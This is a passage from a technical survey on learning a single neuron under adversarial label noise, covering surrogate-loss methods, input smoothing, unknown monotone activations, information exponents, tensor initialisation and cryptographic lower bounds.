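For a ReLU with ‖v‖ = 1 and OPT = 0.0004, the calculation guarantees an error of at most 34·OPT within about 180 steps from w = 0. This is weaker than the bound of 5.8·OPT at the exact minimizer because the proof doesn't bound further progress once w is within order √OPT of v. At that distance the error is already a constant multiple of OPT, so the algorithm doesn't have to minimize the surrogate to accuracy ε.

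Estimated gradients add the ε. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the number of steps T is of order (L/μ)²·log(W/ε), up to logarithmic factors. Each step uses a batch of order d·T·(r_ε² + L²M²). M is a level at which the algorithm clips the labels, and r_ε is a cutoff beyond which large inputs hardly matter. For Gaussian inputs, M is of order LW·√log(1/ε) and r_ε of order √log(1/ε). If L, β and W are constants, the total is

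n = d·polylog(1/ε),

and the running time is O(nd). Clipping changes the best neuron's error by at most ε, so the labels need not be bounded. The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 2/3, and repetition raises this probability, as it does for polynomial regression.

Since μ = β/2, the constant in the bound above is 32·(L/β)² + 2. It is 34 for the ReLU and 130 for softplus, and it diverges as β approaches zero. For Gaussian inputs, however, the slope condition affects the contraction argument only through μ. The same argument therefore works for the sigmoid and erf, using the curvature values behind the table, if the learner projects w back onto the ball of radius W after each step. Their constants then grow like W⁶, compared with W³ at the exact minimizer.

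## Monotone Lipschitz activations, known and unknown

The constants in the GLMtron bounds depend on the curvature of the surrogate loss, and therefore on how steep σ is at typical inputs. A monotone Lipschitz activation can be flat at almost all of these inputs. Two algorithms from 2025 remove this dependence for Gaussian inputs, one for known activations and one for unknown.

### A neuron that is flat on 98% of inputs

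Let σ be a ramp that equals 0 up to t = 2, rises with slope 1 until t = 3, and stays at 1 from there on. It is monotone and 1-Lipschitz. If w has length 1, w·x lands on the slope with probability p = 0.0214. Take two orthogonal unit vectors v and u, and let the labels be

y = σ(v·x) − 0.001·(u·x).

OPT is then about 10^(−6). For Gaussian x, the average E[σ(w·x)·x] equals w times the average slope of σ at w·x. At a unit vector w, the gradient of the surrogate loss is therefore

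p·w − p·v + 0.001·u.

The surrogate's gradient vanishes when w is tilted away from v by 0.001/p ≈ 0.047 radians, up to a tiny change in the length of w. This point is the surrogate's global minimum, and its squared error is about 44·OPT.

All inputs contribute to the noise term 0.001·u, but only the 2.1% on the slope contribute to p·v. For small OPT, the error at the minimum is about OPT/p. Moving the ramp to the interval from 3 to 4 raises this error from 44 to about 760 times OPT, so no single constant multiple of OPT bounds it for all ramps.

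A learner can do better by giving more weight to informative inputs. Suppose that it knows the length of the best weight vector, which we rescale to 1, and only has to rotate w towards v. Let θ be the angle between them, and let x⊥ be the part of x orthogonal to w. For any weight function h, the learner can move w along E[y·h(w·x)·x⊥]. Zarifis and colleagues compare the useful part of this vector with the worst that the noise can do:

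E[y·h(w·x)·x⊥]·v ≥ sin²θ·E[σ′(v·x)·h(w·x)] − √OPT·‖h‖·sin θ,

where ‖h‖² = E[h(t)²]. A constant h gives the surrogate gradient, and h = σ′ gives the gradient of the squared loss. If we scale h so that ‖h‖ = 1 and call E[σ′(v·x)·h(w·x)] the signal, the right side is positive when the signal times sin θ exceeds √OPT.

Given w·x = t, the sum v·x is distributed as t·cos θ + z·sin θ with z Gaussian, so the average slope of the target neuron is T_(cos θ)σ′(t), where T is the noise operator. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the signal is largest when h is proportional to this function, and it then equals ‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖. For the first ramp at small angles, the signal is about √p = 0.146 instead of p = 0.0214. With this h, noise stops progress only at an angle of about 0.007, where the squared distance from the best neuron is about OPT.

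The choice of h also matters at large angles for the steep activation erf(100t), which is within 0.005 of −1 or 1 on 98% of inputs. The table gives the signal for three choices of h.

| Angle θ | h constant | h = σ′ | h = T_(cos θ)σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 radians | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.99 |
| 0.005 radians | 0.80 | 7.14 | 7.21 |

At 30°, the steep parts of the two neurons rarely overlap, so the squared-loss gradient has little signal. They do overlap at small angles, but the surrogate gradient's constant weight makes no use of this. Suppose OPT = 0.01, so the signal times sin θ must exceed 0.1. With the squared-loss gradient, this product is too small at both 30° and 0.05 radians. With the surrogate gradient, it is large enough at 30° but too small below about 0.126 radians, where the squared distance from the best neuron is still 15·OPT. Weighting by the smoothed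 slope keeps the product large enough down to about 0.023 radians, where the squared distance is about 2·OPT.

### Adding noise to the inputs

The learner doesn't know θ, so it cannot use the ideal weight directly. Zarifis and colleagues use T_ρσ′ with a parameter ρ that they adjust as w improves. They obtain this weight by data augmentation: replace each input x by

x̃ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z,

where z is a fresh Gaussian vector, and keep the label y.

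To see the effect, take the gradient of the squared error on the new pairs, keep only the part orthogonal to w, and divide by 2ρ. This leaves

g(w) = (1/ρ)·E[(σ(w·x̃) − y)·σ′(w·x̃)·x̃⊥].

The term with σ(w·x̃) averages to zero, because x̃ is again standard Gaussian, which makes w·x̃ and x̃⊥ independent. In the other term, x̃⊥ is ρx⊥ plus a multiple of z⊥, and the z⊥ part averages to zero as well, since z⊥ is independent of y, x and w·z. Averaging over the remaining noise turns σ′ into T_ρσ′:

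g(w) = −E[y·T_ρσ′(w·x)·x⊥].

A gradient step on the noisy inputs is therefore a step on the original inputs, weighted by the smoothed slope. The extra copies require more computing time but no additional labels. Since σ is known, a learner could instead compute T_ρσ′ by numerical integration.

The key inequality concerns the case where the learner smooths at least as much as the ideal. If 0 < ρ ≤ cos θ < 1 and

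sin θ ≥ 3√OPT/‖T_ρσ′‖,

then

−g(w)·v ≥ (2/3)·‖T_r σ′‖²·sin²θ, with r = √(ρ·cos θ).

The proof uses the earlier bound with h = T_ρσ′. The useful part is then E[T_(cos θ)σ′(t)·T_ρσ′(t)]·sin²θ, which equals ‖T_r σ′‖²·sin²θ because smoothing twice multiplies the parameters. The noise reduces this by at most √OPT·‖T_ρσ′‖·sin θ, which is at most a third of ‖T_ρσ′‖²·sin²θ by the assumption on sin θ. Since ρ ≤ r and less smoothing never lowers the norm, ‖T_ρσ′‖ ≤ ‖T_r σ′‖, so the reduction is at most a third of the useful part.

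Smoothing too much is safe as long as the angle is large, but it raises the angle at which progress stops. The algorithm therefore starts with a small ρ and moves it towards 1:

1. Find a starting vector w whose angle to v is at most some known θ₀, and set ρ = cos θ₀.
2. Draw a batch of examples, add noise with parameter ρ, and estimate g(w).
3. Move w by a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2)/4 in the direction of −g(w), and rescale it to length 1.
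4. Replace 1 − ρ by (1 − 1/256)²·(1 − ρ), and return to step 2.
5. After a number of rounds of order log(L/ε), where L² bounds E[σ′(t)²], test all the vectors on new data and return the best.

The algorithm maintains an upper bound φ on the unknown angle, where ρ = cos φ. Since (1 − cos φ)/2 = sin²(φ/2), step 3 moves w by sin(φ/2)/4, and step 4 multiplies sin(φ/2) by 255/256, so halving the bound takes about 177 rounds.

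The proof shows by induction that θ stays below φ. If θ is close to φ and the noise condition holds, the key inequality guarantees that the step shrinks θ fast enough. If θ is already well below φ, a step may increase it, but the step is too short to push θ past the new φ. Because φ tends to zero, the induction can only end when θ and φ are close and sin θ is of order √OPT/‖T_ρσ′‖. The algorithm doesn't have to detect when this happens, because step 5 tests every vector.

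### From a small angle to a small error

At that point the quantity sin θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖ is of order √OPT. For an arbitrary activation, this doesn't guarantee a small error. Zarifis and colleagues prove only that

L(w) ≤ C·OPT + 4·Σ c_k², summed over k > 1/θ²,

where θ is the largest angle in the region where progress may stop. If σ is a single Hermite polynomial h_k with k just above 1/θ², the second term is 4 times the mean square of σ. Smoothing has removed most of the function, so the gradient carries little information about it.

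Monotone activations cannot oscillate like this. For small enough θ, their squared coefficients beyond degree 1/θ² sum to at most a constant times sin²θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖². For a step at the origin, both this sum and sin²θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖² are of order θ. The squared coefficients fall like k^(−3/2), so their sum beyond degree 1/θ² is of order θ. The smoothed slope is a bump of width about θ and height about 1/θ, so its mean square is of order 1/θ, and multiplying by sin²θ gives order θ. The proof for other monotone activations approximates σ by staircases with many steps.

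The angle must be small because steps can lie far from the origin. Near t = M, the Gaussian density changes by a factor of about e^(Mθ) over a distance θ, so the comparison needs θ to be at most of order 1/M. For an activation bounded by B, the learner can flatten σ outside [−M, M] at a cost of ε in squared error if

M² = 2·log(4B²/ε) − log log(4B²/ε).

With B = 1, M is 3.2 at ε = 0.01 and 5.3 at ε = 10^(−6), so the starting angle only has to shrink slowly as ε decreases. A random starting vector still won't work, because in high dimension it is almost orthogonal to v.

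To find the starting vector, the algorithm thresholds the labels and learns a halfspace, as Goel and colleagues' early ReLU learner did. This works for any monotone σ because, for every threshold s, the set where σ(v·x) ≥ s is a halfspace with normal vector v. Zarifis and colleagues show that, unless a constant prediction is good enough, there is a threshold s at which the noise changes only a small fraction of the positive labels. An existing algorithm for learning halfspaces with adversarial noise then finds a vector at an angle of order 1/M from v. Here the halfspace only provides a starting point, so its inaccuracy doesn't limit the final error.

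### The theorem for a known activation

For every known monotone L-Lipschitz activation, the algorithm returns a vector with squared error at most C·OPT + ε, where C is an absolute constant. It uses

n = Õ(d·(LW)²/ε + d/ε²)

samples, where Õ hides logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in d and n. The constant C doesn't depend on d, ε, L or W. By contrast, the bound for the surrogate's minimizer in the previous section was about 3,000·OPT for erf at W = 10. To find the length of the best weight vector, the learner tries a grid of lengths, each a factor 1 + r above the last, and keeps the one with the smallest error. Such rescaling would worsen a bound whose constant depends on the steepness of σ, but here it affects only the sample count and the running time.

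The d/ε² term comes from the search for a starting vector and is the larger one unless LW exceeds 1/√ε. The other term depends on the range of the activation more than on its slope. In the version for activations bounded by B, with E[σ′(t)²] ≤ L², the sample count is

Õ(d·B²·log(L/ε)/ε + d/ε²).

A sigmoid has B = 1 whatever the length of its weight vector. Apart from the search for that length, its sample count therefore depends only logarithmically on W.

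The theorem extends to monotone activations that are neither bounded nor Lipschitz, as long as E|σ(t)|^(2+ζ) is at most a constant for some ζ > 0. The first term of the sample count is then of order d/ε^(1 + 2/ζ), up to logarithmic factors. This is d/ε² for a bounded fourth moment, d/ε³ for a bounded third moment and d/ε²¹ for ζ = 0.1.

A bound on the second moment alone is not enough. Let σ be 1/√δ on the top fraction δ of its arguments and 0 elsewhere. Its second moment is 1 for every δ, but a learner needs about 1/δ examples to see a nonzero value, and δ can be arbitrarily small. For ζ > 0, the (2+ζ)-th moment of σ is δ^(−ζ/2), so a bound on this moment keeps δ away from zero.

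### Activations with kinks and jumps

The step function has slope zero everywhere except at its jump, so gradient descent on its squared loss never moves. Its smoothed slope is well defined, however. For a jump from 0 to 1 at the origin,

T_ρσ′(t) = φ(ρt/√(1 − ρ²))/√(1 − ρ²),

where φ is here the standard Gaussian density. This is a bump of width about √(1 − ρ²), which is close to sin θ when ρ is close to cos θ. The algorithm thus gives most weight to inputs within a distance of about θ from the current boundary, where the halfspaces of w and v are most likely to disagree. As w improves, the band becomes narrower.

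An algorithm that evaluates σ′ at sampled points would still miss the jump. It can avoid this by first replacing σ with T_r σ, where r is close enough to 1 that the squared difference is at most ε. For a step, this difference is of order √(1 − r²), so √(1 − r²) must be of order ε. The replacement has a mean squared slope of order 1/ε, which affects the sample count only through log(L/ε).

Smoothness therefore matters much less for the constant-factor guarantee than for the exact one. A kink in the activation raises the exponent of d in polynomial regression, but for the constant-factor guarantee even a jump adds at most a logarithmic factor.

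### Fitting an unknown activation

When σ is unknown, OPT is the smallest error over all weight vectors of length at most W and all activations in the class. For a fixed direction w, a learner can estimate σ by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the sample. It sorts the examples by w·x, and wherever a block of labels has a higher average than the next block, it merges the two and predicts their joint average. If the sorted labels are 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the fit is 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. If σ must also be L-Lipschitz, the learner can bound the slope between neighboring points and compute the fit by solving a convex quadratic program.

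Isotron, which Kalai and Sastry introduced in 2009, alternates between fitting a monotone function f to the labels for the current w and updating w with a GLMtron step that uses f in place of σ. Kakade and colleagues proved in 2011 that a version of this method learns monotone Lipschitz neurons when the inputs lie in the unit ball and the label noise averages to zero at every x. With adversarial labels, f can fit some of the noise, in which case the next update of w uses the wrong activation.

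### One predictor for every activation

Gollakota and colleagues avoid choosing an activation by learning an omnipredictor. Each activation σ has its own surrogate loss, and an omnipredictor is a single function p such that, for every σ in the class, the surrogate loss of the score σ^(−1)(p(x)) is at most ε above that of the best linear score w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ W.

Two properties of p, which Gopalan, Hu and colleagues call calibrated multiaccuracy, are enough:

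- The error y − p(x) has almost no correlation with any coordinate of x.
- Among inputs that receive the same prediction, the average label is close to that prediction.

To see why, let G be an antiderivative of σ, so that the surrogate loss of a score s is G(s) − y·s up to a constant. The first property lets us replace y by p(x) in the average of y·(w·x), and the second lets us do the same in the average of y·σ^(−1)(p(x)). The loss at each x then becomes G(s) − p(x)·s, which is smallest where σ(s) = p(x), so the score σ^(−1)(p(x)) minimizes it at every input. This holds for any σ, and the algorithm that constructs p does not need σ as input.

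What remains is to pass from the surrogate loss to the squared error. If the slope of σ always lies between α > 0 and β, the surrogate loss of a prediction p at a label y exceeds its minimum by at least (y − p)²/(2β) and at most (y − p)²/(2α). Applying the lower bound to the omnipredictor and the upper bound to the best neuron gives a squared error of at most

(β/α)·OPT + 2βε.

For an activation with flat parts, α = 0 and this bound is useless. The proof then compares p with the tilted activation σ(t) + κt, whose slope is at least κ. A larger κ improves the ratio β/α but moves the activation further from σ. For a 1-Lipschitz σ and Gaussian inputs, the best κ is about √OPT/W. This changes the neuron by at most OPT in squared error and makes the ratio of order W/√OPT. Multiplying the ratio by an error of order OPT gives the bound of order W√OPT + ε. If W = 1 and OPT = 0.0001, then κ = 0.01,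 the ratio is 101, and the leading term is 0.04, or 400·OPT.

This result requires labels between 0 and 1 but only bounded second moments for the inputs. Under these assumptions, the error bound has to depend on W. Gollakota and colleagues adapt an SQ lower bound to show that, even for the sigmoid, no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee error OPT^c, with constant c > 0 and no dependence on W. The inputs in their example are far from Gaussian.

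The omnipredictors in this construction are complicated functions that take many samples to learn. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024) obtains simpler ones from a new analysis of Isotron that allows arbitrary labels. Each predictor depends on about 1/ε² weighted sums of the inputs, or about 100 at ε = 0.1. It is still not a single neuron, and Zarifis and colleagues point out that the guarantee is for surrogate losses, not squared error.

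### Alternating fits under adversarial noise

An unknown activation also makes the length of the weight vector ambiguous. Halving w and replacing σ(t) by σ(2t) leaves the neuron unchanged, so the distance ‖w − v‖ no longer measures progress. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (2024) replaces the sharpness condition of the previous section with one that involves only the misalignment between w and v.

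For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, we can compute this condition directly. Let w and v have length 1, and write v = w·cos θ + q·sin θ, where q is a unit vector orthogonal to w. The best prediction from w·x alone is f = T_(cos θ)σ, which is monotone because σ is. With this f, the surrogate gradient E[(f(w·x) − y)·x] has no component along w, since f already predicts the average label at every value of w·x. The whole gradient is −sin θ·E[σ′(t)]·q, and therefore

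E[(f(w·x) − y)·x]·(w − v) = sin²θ·E[σ′(t)].

A step against this gradient rotates w towards v. If σ′(t) ≥ a for all t ≥ 0, the right side is at least (a/2)·sin²θ. This bound is the alignment version of sharpness.

Adversarial noise can cancel the rotation once sin θ is of order √OPT/a. If σ also has slope at most b, the squared distance between the neurons is then of order (b/a)²·OPT. The theorem in the 2024 paper has the same form, with an error of poly(b/a)·OPT + ε, and also covers well-behaved input distributions other than the Gaussian. The ReLU meets the slope conditions with a = b = 1, but the ramp from the start of this section does not, because its slope is zero on most of the positive half-line.

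Smoothing is a natural remedy when the activation is known, but when σ must be learned, the smoothed gradient requires an estimate of σ′, and a good fit to σ can have the wrong slope. For example, a staircase with steps of height 0.01 stays within 0.01 of a straight line, although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, found no way to control the slope error under adversarial noise and gave up the alternation.

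### Finding the direction before the activation

Their algorithm finds a list of candidate directions without estimating σ at all. It divides the inputs into thin slices according to the value of w·x and measures, in each slice, how the labels correlate with the rest of the input:

G_w(t) = E[y·x⊥ | w·x = t].

Without noise, the label in the slice w·x = t is σ(t·cos θ + (q·x)·sin θ), which depends only on q·x. The correlation therefore points along q:

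G_w(t) = sin θ·T_(cos θ)σ′(t)·q.

The factor in front of q contains the ideal weight from the known case, and the learner has found it without knowing σ. If it simply averaged G_w over the slices, it would get the surrogate direction again, in which noise from uninformative slices can drown out the rest. Instead, it computes the matrix

M_w = E[G_w(t)·G_w(t)ᵀ],

in which each slice counts in proportion to the square of its own correlation. Without noise, M_w equals sin²θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖²·qqᵀ, and its top eigenvector is q.

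With adversarial labels, Wang and colleagues show that M_w assigns at most 2·OPT to any direction orthogonal to q, and at least (1/16)·sin²θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖² to q. If sin θ·‖T_(cos θ)σ′‖ is at least 40√OPT, the top eigenvector of the matrix estimated from data is within 45° of q or −q. Moving w a short distance along this eigenvector, with the right sign, reduces θ. The algorithm can repeat this step until w reaches the same region as in the known case, where the error is of order OPT.

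The full procedure is:

1. Threshold the labels at about B/√ε evenly spaced levels, where B bounds |σ|, and run the halfspace learner on each version. One of the resulting vectors is close enough to v to start from.
2. From each starting vector, and for each value on a grid of initial angles, repeatedly compute the top eigenvector of M_w and move w along it, with steps that shrink at a fixed rate.
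3. For every vector found on the way, fit a monotone activation of bounded range and slope to the data.
4. Return the pair of vector and activation with the smallest error on the sample.

Only step 3 uses the activation. If a candidate w is good, σ(w·x) has error of order OPT, and the best monotone fit does at least about as well.

An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the algorithm picks one at random in each of its T rounds. All T choices are correct with probability at least 2^(−T). Since T is of order log(L/ε), repeating the run 2^T times keeps the running time polynomial, but the degree of the polynomial is very large. In the pseudocode, the bound on the angle shrinks by a factor of 127/128 per round, so reducing it tenfold takes 294 rounds, for which the proof uses about 10^88 repetitions.

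Monotonicity lets a learner choose the sign without guessing at random. Let e be the top eigenvector, signed so that it points towards q. Since σ′ ≥ 0, the noiseless part of e·G_w(t) is nonnegative in every slice, while the noise has a root mean square of at most √OPT. When the condition with the factor 40 holds, the slices where e·G_w(t) is positive therefore contribute far more to its mean square than the other slices do. The learner can check which sign has this property using the data it already has.

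The theorem gives error C·OPT + ε for all monotone activations with a bounded moment of order 2 + ζ, again with an absolute constant C. This includes every monotone Lipschitz activation, step functions, and ReLUs with any bias. For activations with |σ| ≤ B and E[σ′(t)²] ≤ L², the algorithm uses on the order of

d²·B¹²·L⁸·log(dBL/ε)/ε¹⁰

samples.

| Result | σ known? | Activations | Squared error | Output |
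|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarifis and colleagues | yes | monotone, bounded (2 + ζ) moment | C·OPT + ε | neuron |
| Gollakota and colleagues | no | monotone, 1-Lipschitz | O(W√OPT) + ε | omnipredictor |
| Hu and colleagues | no | those of single-index models | no direct bound | function of about 1/ε² weighted sums |
| *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* | no | slope at most b, and at least a for t ≥ 0 | poly(b/a)·OPT + ε | neuron |
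| Wang and colleagues | no | monotone, bounded (2 + ζ) moment | C·OPT + ε | neuron |

The two constant-factor theorems for general monotone activations differ mainly in their sample counts. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and B = L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, learning with a known activation takes about 10⁴ samples and learning with an unknown one takes about 10¹⁴. The extra factor of d arises because the learner must estimate a d × d matrix accurately for every possible w. Most of the powers of 1/ε arise because the slices have width ε²/(BL)², so each contains only a small share of the data.

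## Non-monotone and strongly biased activations

With a monotone activation and noiseless labels, E[yx] points along the hidden vector v, because it equals v times the average slope of σ. The rises and falls of a non-monotone activation can cancel, which makes the average slope zero and E[yx] = 0 for every v. This can happen even when the activation is smooth. For example, t² − 1 has average slope E[2t] = 0 under the Gaussian. With adversarial labels, E[yx] for such an activation comes entirely from the noise and can have length √OPT.

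### The information exponent

The information exponent k* of an activation is the smallest degree k ≥ 1 at which its Hermite coefficient c_k is nonzero. Three examples:

- For σ(t) = t, c₁ = E[t²] = 1, so k* = 1.
- For σ(t) = t² − 1, c₁ = E[t³ − t] = 0 and c₂ = √2, so k* = 2.
- For σ(t) = t³ − 3t, c₁ = E[t⁴ − 3t²] = 3 − 3 = 0, c₂ = 0 because the function is odd, and c₃ = √6, so k* = 3.

The exponent can be smaller than the degree. The function t³ has c₁ = E[t⁴] = 3, so its exponent is 1, and subtracting 3t removes the part that contributes to E[yx]. The activations t² and |t| have exponent k* = 2. They arise in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from measurements whose signs are unknown.

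The non-monotone activations in common use have k* = 1. For GELU, c₁ = E[t²·Φ(t)] = 1/2 by symmetry, and the same holds for Swish, which is t times the sigmoid of t. If v has length 1, E[yx] is therefore v/2 plus a noise vector of length at most √OPT, so the angle θ between E[yx] and v satisfies sin θ ≤ 2√OPT. Since E[σ′(t)²] ≈ 0.456 for GELU, the squared distance between the neurons with these two directions is at most about 1.8·OPT when OPT is small. The total error is then at most about 5.5·OPT, close to the 5.8·OPT for the ReLU, so GELU's dip below zero does not weaken the guarantee here.

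### What happens at a random start

Let w be a random unit vector and let m = w·v be its overlap with v. The squared coordinates of w add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and m is typically about 1/√d in absolute value, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

Wu (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*, follows gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on noiseless labels, keeping w on the unit sphere. The overlap then changes at the rate

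(1 − m²)·Σ k·c_k²·m^(k−1), summed over k ≥ 1.

Near m = 0, the term with k = k* dominates, so the rate is of order d^(−(k*−1)/2). Starting from m = 0.01, the overlap reaches a constant size after about 2 units of time for h₂ and about 33 for h₃. In general, this time is of order log d for k* = 2 and √d for k* = 3.

The sign of the overlap m also matters. For σ = h₂ + h₃, Wu finds a bad local minimum at m = −2/3, and gradient descent ends there with probability close to 1/2. The squared error at this minimum is 100/27 ≈ 3.7, whereas predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 2. GELU has no such minimum. Its degree-1 term contributes 0.25 to the sum in m's rate of change, and the even-degree terms can subtract at most 0.206, so m increases from every start except −v.

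Adversarial labels are a more serious obstacle for k* ≥ 2. For σ = h_k, let q be the unit vector along the component of v orthogonal to w. The useful part of the gradient along q is k·m^(k−1)·√(1 − m²). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the noise can contribute up to √k·√OPT. The table compares these two quantities at m = 0.01.

| σ | k* | Useful part | OPT at which noise can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
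| h₂ | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| h₃ | 3 | 0.0003 | 3·10^(−8) |

A learner that must tolerate a constant OPT therefore needs a starting point whose overlap with v doesn't shrink with d. Random guessing would take exponentially many attempts to find one.

### Finding a start with tensors

In 2024 Wang and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time constant-factor learner for activations with k* ≥ 2. They assume that σ is known and that the weight vectors have length 1. After scaling σ to mean square 1, they require three things:

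- |c_k*| is at least some positive constant.
- E[σ(t)⁴] is bounded.
- E[σ′(t)²] is bounded.

E[yx] does not help find v when k* ≥ 2, so the learner uses products of k* coordinates instead. Let He_k(x) be the d × d × … × d array (a tensor) of suitably scaled Hermite products of total degree k. For k = 2, it is the matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√2. Without noise, the entry of E[y·He_k(x)] at position (i₁, …, i_k) is c_k times the product of the corresponding coordinates of v.

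For k* = 2, the average is the matrix c₂·vvᵀ plus a noise matrix of norm at most √OPT. The average's leading eigenvector is close to v or −v. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard bound on how far noise can move an eigenvector, gives sin θ ≤ √OPT/(|c₂| − √OPT). For σ = h₂ and small OPT, the error is therefore at most about 5.8·OPT before any gradient steps.

Higher-order tensors lack such a convenient eigenvector computation, so the algorithm flattens them into matrices. It uses a method that Richard and Montanari proposed in 2014 for tensors with random Gaussian noise:

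1. Average y·He_k*(x) over the sample. Arrange the entries in a matrix with d^l rows and d^(k*−l) columns, where l = ⌊k*/2⌋.
2. Compute the top left singular vector of this matrix. Without noise, its entries are the products of l coordinates of v.
3. Arrange these d^l numbers in a matrix with d rows, and return its top left singular vector.

At d = 100 and k* = 4, the matrix in step 1 has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns.

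The method tolerates adversarial noise because it only compares the tensor with arrays whose squared entries add up to 1. For such an array A, the inner product of He_k(x) with A has mean square at most 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the noise changes the result by at most √OPT in any dimension.

Wang and colleagues prove that the starting vector has an overlap of at least 1 − 1/k* with v if OPT ≤ c_k*²/(64k*)². If OPT is larger, every unit vector has an error within a constant factor of OPT, so any output suffices. But that constant is very large. At k* = 2 and c₂ = 1, the cutoff is OPT = 0.00006, so this step alone makes C tens of thousands.

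A singular vector is determined only up to sign, so the learner can run the rest of the algorithm from both w and −w and keep the result that does better on new data. This also handles activations like h₂ + h₃.

### Gradient steps on one Hermite term

The second phase uses only the degree-k* term of σ. It minimizes −c_k*·E[y·h_k*(w·x)] by taking gradient steps along the sphere, each with a fresh batch of examples.

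When m ≥ 1 − 1/k*, the factor m^(k*−1) is at least 1/e. The useful part of the gradient is therefore at least k*·|c_k*|·sin θ/e, and the noise is at most √k*·√OPT, leaving out a factor of |c_k*| common to both. Progress continues until sin θ is of order √OPT/|c_k*|. In the proof, the squared distance to v shrinks by about 3.4% per step, so halving it takes about 20 steps. The derivative identity turns the final angle into a squared error of order E[σ′(t)²]·OPT + ε.

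The total number of samples is

n = Õ(d^⌈k*/2⌉ + d/ε),

where Õ also hides factors that depend on k*. The tensor start needs d^⌈k*/2⌉ samples because it must estimate a matrix with that many columns. At d = 1,000, this is a thousand for k* = 1 or 2, a million for 3 or 4, and a billion for 5 or 6. The gradient phase costs only d/ε. Using the tensor method alone to reach the same accuracy would multiply the larger term by 1/ε.

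Both phases use only correlations with y, so they fit the CSQ model. The counting argument for single queries shows that CSQ algorithms need a tolerance of about d^(−k*/4), which corresponds to roughly d^(k*/2) samples, even when the labels are noiseless. The algorithm's sample count matches this bound for even k* and exceeds it by a factor of √d for odd k*.

### Transforming the labels

General SQ algorithms can avoid the dependence on k* by applying a nonlinear function to the labels. For example, suppose y = h₃(v·x) with no noise. Then E[yx] = 0, but E[y³x] ≈ 22v, so cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

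*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that this exponent is at most 2 for every polynomial. Their training method learns polynomial neurons from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the labels have independent random noise. It reuses examples, so a second gradient step can apply a nonlinear function to a label that influenced the first.

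These results assume that y depends on x only through v·x, apart from independent noise. An adversary can make y depend on other directions. Wang and colleagues show how this affects two methods that work well without adversarial noise.

One method averages the loss over random directions around w, which reduces the number of samples gradient descent needs without noise from about d^(k*−1) to d^(k*/2). At a random start, the useful part of the smoothed gradient is of order d^(−k*/2), but adversarial noise can reach √OPT·d^(−k*/4), so the method tolerates OPT only up to order d^(−k*/2).

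The other method, the partial trace, reduces a tensor to a d × d matrix by summing along diagonals, which for k = 4 means adding d slices of the tensor. Random noise largely cancels in the sum, but an adversary can line up the noise in all d slices and make an unrelated direction the top eigenvector. An OPT of order 1/d is enough for this. Flattening the tensor avoids the problem because it doesn't sum the slices.

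Neither counterexample rules out label transformations as such. Cubing is fragile because a few altered labels can dominate the average. Clipping the labels to [−1, 1] is much safer, since it never increases the difference between two labels. For σ = h₃,

E[clip(y)·x] = −0.246·v + a noise vector of length at most √OPT.

Reversing this average gives a direction with sin θ ≤ √OPT/0.246. Since E[σ′(t)²] = 3, the error is at most about 65·OPT for small OPT. About d/ε samples suffice, compared with d² for the tensor start. If the generative exponent is 2, the same argument works with the matrix E[T(y)·(xxᵀ − I)] for a suitable bounded Lipschitz function T. A constant-factor guarantee for a fixed polynomial activation therefore requires only about d samples at fixed ε, although the constant depends on the polynomial. The CSQ bound does not apply because clipping is not a correlational query.

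Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, also use squared labels, but under a different corruption model. An adversary may replace a small constant fraction η of the examples, inputs included, and the other labels have mean-zero noise of variance s². Their algorithm starts from the top eigenvector of a robust estimate of E[y²·xxᵀ]. It then runs gradient descent in a region around v where the squared loss is convex and whose radius does not depend on d. With Õ(d) samples, it finds v to within O(s√η) for GELU, Swish and phase retrieval. In the agnostic model, the adversary cannot change the inputs but may change every label slightly, so neither guarantee implies the other.

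### Smooth neurons that oscillate

The function cos(ωt) is analytic and has k* = 2 for every ω > 0, but k* does not measure the size of the degree-2 coefficient. The degree-2 term accounts for 92% of the function's variance at ω = 1 but only a fraction of about 10^(−8) at ω = 5, because the weight is concentrated near degree ω², as it is for the sine.

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study labels

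y = cos(ω·(v·x)) + noise, with ω ≥ 4π√d.

At d = 100, ω and the Lipschitz constant are both at least 126. The noise is at most ν in absolute value, where ν may be as small as any fixed inverse power of d. If quantum computers cannot approximate shortest lattice vectors in polynomial time, then provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than a constant prediction.

The reduction starts from the continuous version of learning with errors, as in the lattice bound for the ReLU, here with period 2π/ω. It replaces the number t paired with each input by cos(ωt), which removes the effect of the modulus because cos(ωt) has the same period. The results are labels from a cosine neuron if the numbers were generated using a hidden direction v, but if the numbers are random, no predictor can beat a constant.

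This lower bound also rules out constant-factor guarantees. If ν = 1/d, OPT is at most 1/d², while a constant prediction has an error of about 1/2. Even an error of d·OPT + ε is far below what any polynomial-time algorithm can reach.

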